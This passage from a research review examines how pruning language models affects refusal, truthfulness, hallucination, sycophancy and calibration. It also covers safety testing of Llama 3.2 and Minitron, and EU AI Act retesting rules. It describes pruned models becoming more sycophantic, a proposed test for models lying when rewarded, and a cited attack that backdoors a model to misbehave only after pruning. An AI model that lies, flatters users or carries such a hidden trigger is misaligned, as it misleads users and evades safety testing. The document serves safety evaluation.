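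As with refusal, a lack of instruction training in the Minitron models could by itself explain many of the unusable answers. The results are a reason to be careful about using such a model as it is, but they don't show that width pruning makes a model less truthful.

Three other results add little evidence. Yang, He and colleagues don't separate LLM-Pruner's TruthfulQA result from its robustness result or say which version of TruthfulQA they used. If it was MC2, the badly damaged pruned models could have gained points just by becoming less confident. Hasan and colleagues found almost no change in TruthfulQA scores when they pruned attention weights with Wanda. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko report that Addition by Subtraction makes models more truthful, but that method restores every deleted neuron at the end of training, so the more truthful model is full-size.

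### Invented details and sycophancy

A model hallucinates when it invents a detail and presents it as fact. Von Rad and colleagues tested for this with HaluEval, which includes questions, dialogues and summaries. If they used the two-option format that Abbas and colleagues described, random guessing would score about 50%.

On summaries, the unpruned Llama scored 47%, the shallower Minitron 48% and the narrower one 52%. With about 100 examples per task, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 10 points. All three models may have been guessing, in which case the test couldn't have detected any harm from pruning.

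On dialogues, the unpruned Qwen2.5-7B scored 23%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it usually chose the invented version. It scored 50% after Wanda pruning in the 2:4 pattern, and a smaller model distilled from it with Low-Rank Clone scored 48%. On this benchmark, the higher scores count as better resistance to hallucination, but a model that had lost its preference for the invented version and chose at random would score about the same.

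Recognising an invented detail is also a different task from writing an accurate summary. Xu and colleagues had models summarise news articles, but measured only how many two-word sequences each summary shared with a reference summary. The score fell from 7.5 to between 3.8 and 6.3 when they pruned half the weights after instruction training. A summary that gets one name or number wrong can still share most of its wording with the reference, so a better test would check each claim against the article.

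The sycophancy results are even harder to interpret. Von Rad and colleagues used 179 prompts that invite sycophantic answers and 240 pairs of opposing opinions. The unpruned Llama scored 3.7, the shallower Minitron 2.7 and the narrower one 1.4. In their average, the researchers treat a higher score as better, which would mean both pruned models became more sycophantic. But every compressed version of Llama and Qwen scored below its parent, including the 8-bit models, which otherwise behaved much like the originals. The paper doesn't explain the scale, and the highest score was only 4.1.

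The sycophancy measure is uncertain, and it makes up a quarter of the truthfulness average. The narrower Minitron's published average is 54% of its parent's score, or 60% if sycophancy is left out.

### Confidence after pruning

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% sure. This has nothing to do with calibration data. The usual measure sorts answers into groups $b$ by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

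$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}_b-\mathrm{confidence}_b\big|.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in a group and $n$ is the total number of answers. If a model assigns 90% confidence to 200 of 1,000 answers but only 140 of those 200 (70%) are correct, that group adds $0.2\times0.2=0.04$ to the error.

None of the four studies reports this measure, and there seems to be little evidence on it for structurally pruned language models. Martra's MC2 results suggest that pruning lowers confidence, but he did not measure confidence directly. Lower confidence could be appropriate in a model that has lost knowledge. But if accuracy falls faster than confidence, the pruned model will be wrong more often while sounding nearly as sure as before.

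A useless model can also have a low calibration error. For example, a model that guesses on four-option questions and gives 25% confidence every time has an error of about zero. Researchers would therefore need to report accuracy as well, and to test models both right after pruning and after retraining. Distillation might help, because it penalises a pruned model for assigning high probability to a token that the original model gives low probability, but this applies only to text like the retraining data.

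### Deception

No published study appears to have tested structurally pruned models for deception. TruthfulQA doesn't test for it because a model may repeat a myth without having learned that it is false. Sycophancy tests come closer, but a model that agrees with a user may just be unsure of the answer.

To test directly whether a model lies, researchers could first ask it a set of factual questions neutrally, repeating each one several times to find which answers it gives consistently. They could then ask the same questions in a setting that rewards a false answer, such as a role-play in which the model is a salesperson whose product has a known fault. An answer that contradicts the model's consistent earlier answer would count as a possible lie.

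Researchers would have to measure lies as a share of the facts that each model still knows. Suppose that the parent knows 80 of 100 facts and lies about 20 of those 80, while the pruned model knows 40 and lies about 10. The pruned model tells half as many lies, but the rate is 25% for both models. Pruning can also make answers less consistent, so researchers would need to repeat the neutral questions after the test and subtract the contradictions that occur without any reason to lie.

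## Released compressed models and the rules on retesting them

Researchers made most of the pruned models described so far only for study. Companies also release pruned models for public use, usually after far more retraining. The papers and model cards for the best-known releases compare the small models' abilities with those of larger ones but give almost no figures on refusal.

### What developers tested

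Meta's model card *Llama 3.2 1B* describes two small models, 1B and 3B, released in September 2024. The 1B base model is one of the most popular compressed models, with about 1.5 million downloads in a single month. Meta pruned both models and trained them on up to 9 trillion tokens, using the output probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as targets. It then made the chat versions through several rounds of alignment, each combining training on example answers, selection of the best of several generated answers, and direct preference optimisation.

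The model card gives no details of what Meta removed. Meta probably started from Llama 3.1 8B. If so, the 1B model kept 16 of the 32 layers and 2,048 of the 4,096 hidden dimensions, which would mean Meta pruned both depth and width.

Experts tried to provoke harmful answers with adversarial prompts, and Meta built test sets for the same purpose. But Meta ran these test sets on systems that combined a Llama model with separate filters for prompts and answers, so a good result could have come from the filters. The card gives no refusal rate or attack success rate for either small model. It does compare both with Llama 3.1 8B on ability tests. On MMLU, for example, the chat versions scored 49.3% (1B), 63.4% (3B) and 69.4% (8B).

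Meta relied on tests of much larger models to assess the most serious risks of its 1B and 3B models. It had studied whether Llama 3.1 70B and 405B would help malicious users plan attacks with chemical or biological weapons, and whether 405B would help with cyberattacks. It concluded that this testing also covered the 1B and 3B models, which it describes as "smaller and less capable derivatives of Llama 3.1". But Meta warns that systems built on smaller models will have a different alignment profile from larger systems, and it asks developers to run their own safety tests before deploying an application.

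NVIDIA's papers on its Minitron models focus on ability. Muralidharan and colleagues recommend width pruning over depth pruning for models of up to 15 billion parameters, and retraining by distillation alone. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) applies the method to Llama 3.1 8B and produces two models of about 4 billion parameters, one narrower and one with fewer layers. NVIDIA retrained both on 94 billion tokens, compared with the 15 trillion used to train the parent. It also made instruction-trained versions. The tests the paper names for them cover knowledge, science, mathematics, coding, function calls, instruction following and conversation, but not refusal.

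| Release | What pruning removed | Training afterwards | Safety testing described | Comparison with a larger Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | Not stated | Up to 9 trillion tokens, then several rounds of alignment | Expert attacks; test sets run with filters attached; weapons and cyber results carried over | Ability only |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B | Width in one version, layers in the other | 94 billion tokens of distillation; instruction training for some versions | None among the named tests | Ability only |

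Among newer releases, Mistral's Ministral 3 models follow roughly the same order of steps as Llama 3.2.

### Why a release can't isolate the effect of pruning

When a developer repeats safety training after pruning, the difference between the parent's refusal rate and the small model's combines at least three effects:

$$R_{\text{small}}-R_{\text{parent}}=\Delta_{\text{pruning}}+\Delta_{\text{retraining}}+\Delta_{\text{safety training}}.$$

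Testing only the parent and the released model can't separate the effect of pruning from the effects of later training. Suppose the parent refuses 95% of harmful requests and the released model refuses 93%. Pruning might have lowered the refusal rate by 60 points and general retraining by another 15, before new safety training raised it by 73. Or pruning and retraining might have had no effect, and slightly more permissive safety data might have lowered the rate by two points.

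If the developer pruned a base model, as Mistral did, the only question is whether the smaller model learns safe behaviour less well. The developer could test this by training an ordinary model of the same size, giving it the same safety training and comparing the two. If the parent was already aligned, the developer could instead test the model after each stage.

Some differences are also intentional. Meta reports that it paid close attention to refusals of harmless prompts and to the tone of refusals, and it included borderline prompts in its safety data. A Llama 3.2 model that refuses less often than an older Llama may therefore be behaving as Meta intended.

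Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's comparison of training methods includes one of Meta's pruned models, Llama-3.2-3B, and a larger relative, Llama-3-8B. Before any extra training, the pruned model answered only slightly more jailbreak prompts than the larger one, and the two refused about as many harmless prompts. Llama-3-8B belongs to the generation before Llama 3.1, so it isn't the model that Llama-3.2-3B was pruned from. The similarity still suggests that a pruned model can be about as resistant to jailbreaks as a larger one if it gets thorough safety training, but it doesn't show that pruning itself was harmless.

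The Minitron models pose the opposite problem, because their low refusal rates in the benchmark by von Rad and colleagues may simply reflect a lack of safety training. According to *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, the public version with fewer layers was released as it stood after distillation. This supports the explanation if von Rad and colleagues tested that version. *On the Limits* also treats the model's poor mathematics and coding scores as only suggestive evidence about depth pruning, because the model differs from those in its own experiments in pruning ratio, choice of layers, training data and later training.

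The cause of the lower refusal rate matters less to someone who deploys such a model as a chatbot, because either way a safety report on the aligned Llama would not describe the model people are using.

### When a modifier becomes responsible under EU law

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, roughly the organisation that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who counts as a provider, and usually treat a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Only providers of models with "systemic risk", which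 the Act presumes when training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, must also assess and reduce those risks.

Someone who modifies another provider's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

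Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B shows how this test treats a pruned model, since NVIDIA modified a model that Meta had trained. The guidelines offer an approximation for the compute $C$ of a model with $P$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens:

$$C\approx 6PD.$$

For the parent and for the retraining of the pruned model, this gives

$$C_{\text{parent}}\approx 6\times(8\times10^{9})\times(15\times10^{12})=7.2\times10^{23},$$

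$$C_{\text{retraining}}\approx 6\times(4\times10^{9})\times(94\times10^{9})\approx 2.3\times10^{21}.$$

The retraining took about 0.3% as much compute as the parent's training. Including the compute used to run the parent during distillation would raise this to only about 0.5%. To cross the one-third threshold, NVIDIA would have needed to retrain the small model on about 10 trillion tokens, more than a hundred times as many as it used.

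Lighter retraining uses very little compute compared with the original training. Dhoka and colleagues retrained their pruned Qwen2.5-1.5B on one million tokens, which takes at most about $9\times10^{15}$ FLOP. The Commission estimates $1.66\times10^{23}$ FLOP for training an unnamed model with the same size and token count as the original Qwen, so the retraining used less than one part in 18 million of that. Yet depending on the retraining text, the pruned model refused either half of the unsafe prompts or nearly all of them. Both versions took essentially the same compute, so no compute threshold could separate them. Deleting components without retraining takes practically no compute.

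The Commission based the test on compute because modifications usually involve training on more data, and it expects a model trained that much further to change significantly. Pruning doesn't fit this reasoning because it can transform a model using almost no compute. The general principle behind the test could still apply, since the guidelines call the one-third figure indicative and require a case-by-case assessment. But in its *General FAQ*, the Commission treats the figure more like a rule and expects modifiers to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". Neither document is legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

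A modifier who crosses the threshold still has only limited duties unless the parent model has systemic risk. For example, the documentation has to cover only the modification. Nearly all the parent models in the pruning experiments were trained with far less than $10^{25}$ FLOP, so the systemic-risk duties would not normally apply to them or their compressed versions.

The rules work differently for a company that prunes its own model, because the guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after its large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. They mention distillation and quantisation as examples of techniques that blur the boundaries. The provider's duties therefore continue, but pruning doesn't automatically create a new model that needs a new set of documents. Llama 3.2 would be a borderline case, because 9 trillion tokens of training after pruning could count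 as a new pretraining run.

Estimates of such a model's training compute are also uncertain. Another of the Commission's unnamed examples took 370,000 GPU hours, the same as Llama 3.2 1B, from which the Commission estimates $6.5\times10^{23}$ FLOP. The formula based on parameters and tokens gives only $6.6\times10^{22}$ FLOP for the Llama model. The first estimate is well above the threshold for general-purpose models and the second is below it, although the guidelines accept both methods and expect estimates to be accurate to within 30%.

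Whether a model exceeds the systemic-risk threshold also depends on where its weights came from. The compute spent training existing weights counts toward the total for any model that starts from them, but a larger model's compute doesn't count toward the total for a model trained from scratch to imitate it. A pruned version of a model trained with $3\times10^{25}$ FLOP would therefore seem to stay above the threshold however small it became, while an equally small imitation trained from scratch could fall well below it. The guidelines don't discuss a pruned model whose parent is also its teacher, but the rule on reused weights seems to fit it better.

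### Models that resemble ones already assessed

Providers of models with systemic risk can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Its safety rules are in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online. The people who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, and the European Commission also says the chapter is relevant only to a small number.

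The Code reduces the testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared or have passed a full risk assessment, and the company must know it well. The company then has to show, for each systemic risk, that

- it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm;
- the new model scores no higher, apart from negligible or harmless differences, on short tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk;
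- it knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to believe that the risk is higher.

A heavily pruned model will usually meet the condition on scores because it has lost ability. A company that never measures refusal after pruning may also meet the condition on known differences, simply because it knows of none. The Code does require a safety margin wide enough to account for uncertainty, and a regulator could argue that the published evidence already makes weaker refusal foreseeable. But the conditions specify short tests only for ability, not for whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

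If a model qualifies, the company can skip independent external evaluation and doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to the model, update its report on the model every six months or publish a summary of that report. The company must still assess risks before release and update its report when a change undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. If it makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. One example in the Code is a material change in a model's tendencies, and a company can hardly judge whether pruning has caused one without testing for it.

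Companies that follow the Code must also write their own safety frameworks. These set trigger points for lighter tests between full assessments, such as elapsed time, training compute or stage of development. A company could make compression a trigger, but the Code doesn't require it. The Code also calls for tests of whether safeguards withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and further training. Anyone who can download a model can also prune it, so it would make sense to include pruning in those tests for models with public weights.

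The Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some of the requests concerned safety, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the companies that received them.

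California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A developer must publish a report when it releases such a model or a "substantially modified" version of one. It is unclear whether that phrase covers pruning with little retraining. As in the EU, most models that people prune are too small for the law to apply.

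### How much retesting is enough

Meta's reasoning about weapons is the most persuasive argument for relying on the parent's results. If a large model can't give an attacker meaningful help, a small model derived from it, which knows less, presumably can't either. The harm from a model depends on how often it complies and on how often its answers are useful when it does:

$$\Pr[\text{useful harmful answer}]=\Pr[\text{complies}]\times\Pr[\text{useful}\mid\text{complies}].$$

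The product can't exceed its second factor, so if a fully cooperative parent would be no use to an attacker, the smaller model's loss of refusal hardly matters. This holds only if the parent's tests measured its ability without refusals interfering. If the parent seemed harmless because it declined to help, its results don't show that a derivative is harmless, since the derivative may no longer decline.

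A small model may be quite capable of helping with more ordinary harms, such as fraud or harassment. If a parent model complied with 2% of harmful requests and 90% of those answers were useful, it would give useful answers to 1.8% of harmful requests. If its pruned version complied with 40% and 60% of those answers were useful, the figure would be 24%, even though the pruned model is less capable. Small models also tend to run on phones and other limited devices, for which Meta recommends lighter filters, so safety depends more on the model's own refusals.

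Smaller models also don't perform worse on every test. Llama 3.2 3B matched Llama 3.1 8B on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions (both scored 32.8%), and nearly matched it on one test of function calls (67.0% versus 67.1%). These comparisons don't refute Meta's argument, which relies on tests of much larger models, but they show that a developer should measure the relevant ability instead of inferring it from size.

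The case for full retesting is that pruning can change refusal, jailbreak resistance, over-refusal and truthfulness in different ways, and the parent model's scores don't predict how. Sabotage is also a risk. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can prepare a model to misbehave only after someone prunes it with a method that sets individual weights to zero. A pruned model can therefore be unsafe even if its parent passed every test.

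Full retesting is slow and expensive, however. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most combinations of risk and test method. Xu and colleagues made 35 compressed versions of each model they studied, and testing one model's versions in turn for 20 days each would take 700 working days, nearly three years. A developer can reasonably answer that it needs to test only the version it releases, but that doesn't help much with open models, which thousands of people can compress on their own computers. Few of them could pay for a full assessment, and a rule that required one would probably discourage careful developers while careless ones ignored it.

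A short paired test costs very little. The developer gives the parent and the derivative the same few hundred harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks, and the same harmless ones, then has a person read some of the answers. Writing an answer takes about $2P$ FLOP per token. For 1,000 prompts with answers of 300 tokens, a parent of 8 billion parameters and a derivative of 4 billion would together need about

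$$2\times(8+4)\times10^{9}\times300{,}000\approx7\times10^{15}\ \text{FLOP},$$

which is about three millionths of the compute that NVIDIA used to retrain its 4B model. Judging the answers would cost more than producing them, but still far less than a full assessment.

The main objection is that a short test detects only the changes it is designed to detect. It could easily miss a hidden trigger or a very rare failure, and it wouldn't reveal a dangerous ability unless it included questions about it. It also measures only change, so a derivative as unsafe as its parent would pass. Developers therefore need to set a limit on the derivative's own rate of harmful answers as well as on the difference between the two models.

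Companies could also use the paired test to decide when a full assessment is worth doing. The Code already tells them to run lighter tests between full assessments and to investigate further if the results warrant it. A clear drop in refusal would be one reason to investigate further. Another would be that the parent's developer judged it safe mainly because it refuses dangerous requests, since even a small loss of refusal in the derivative could then expose an ability that the parent's refusals had blocked.
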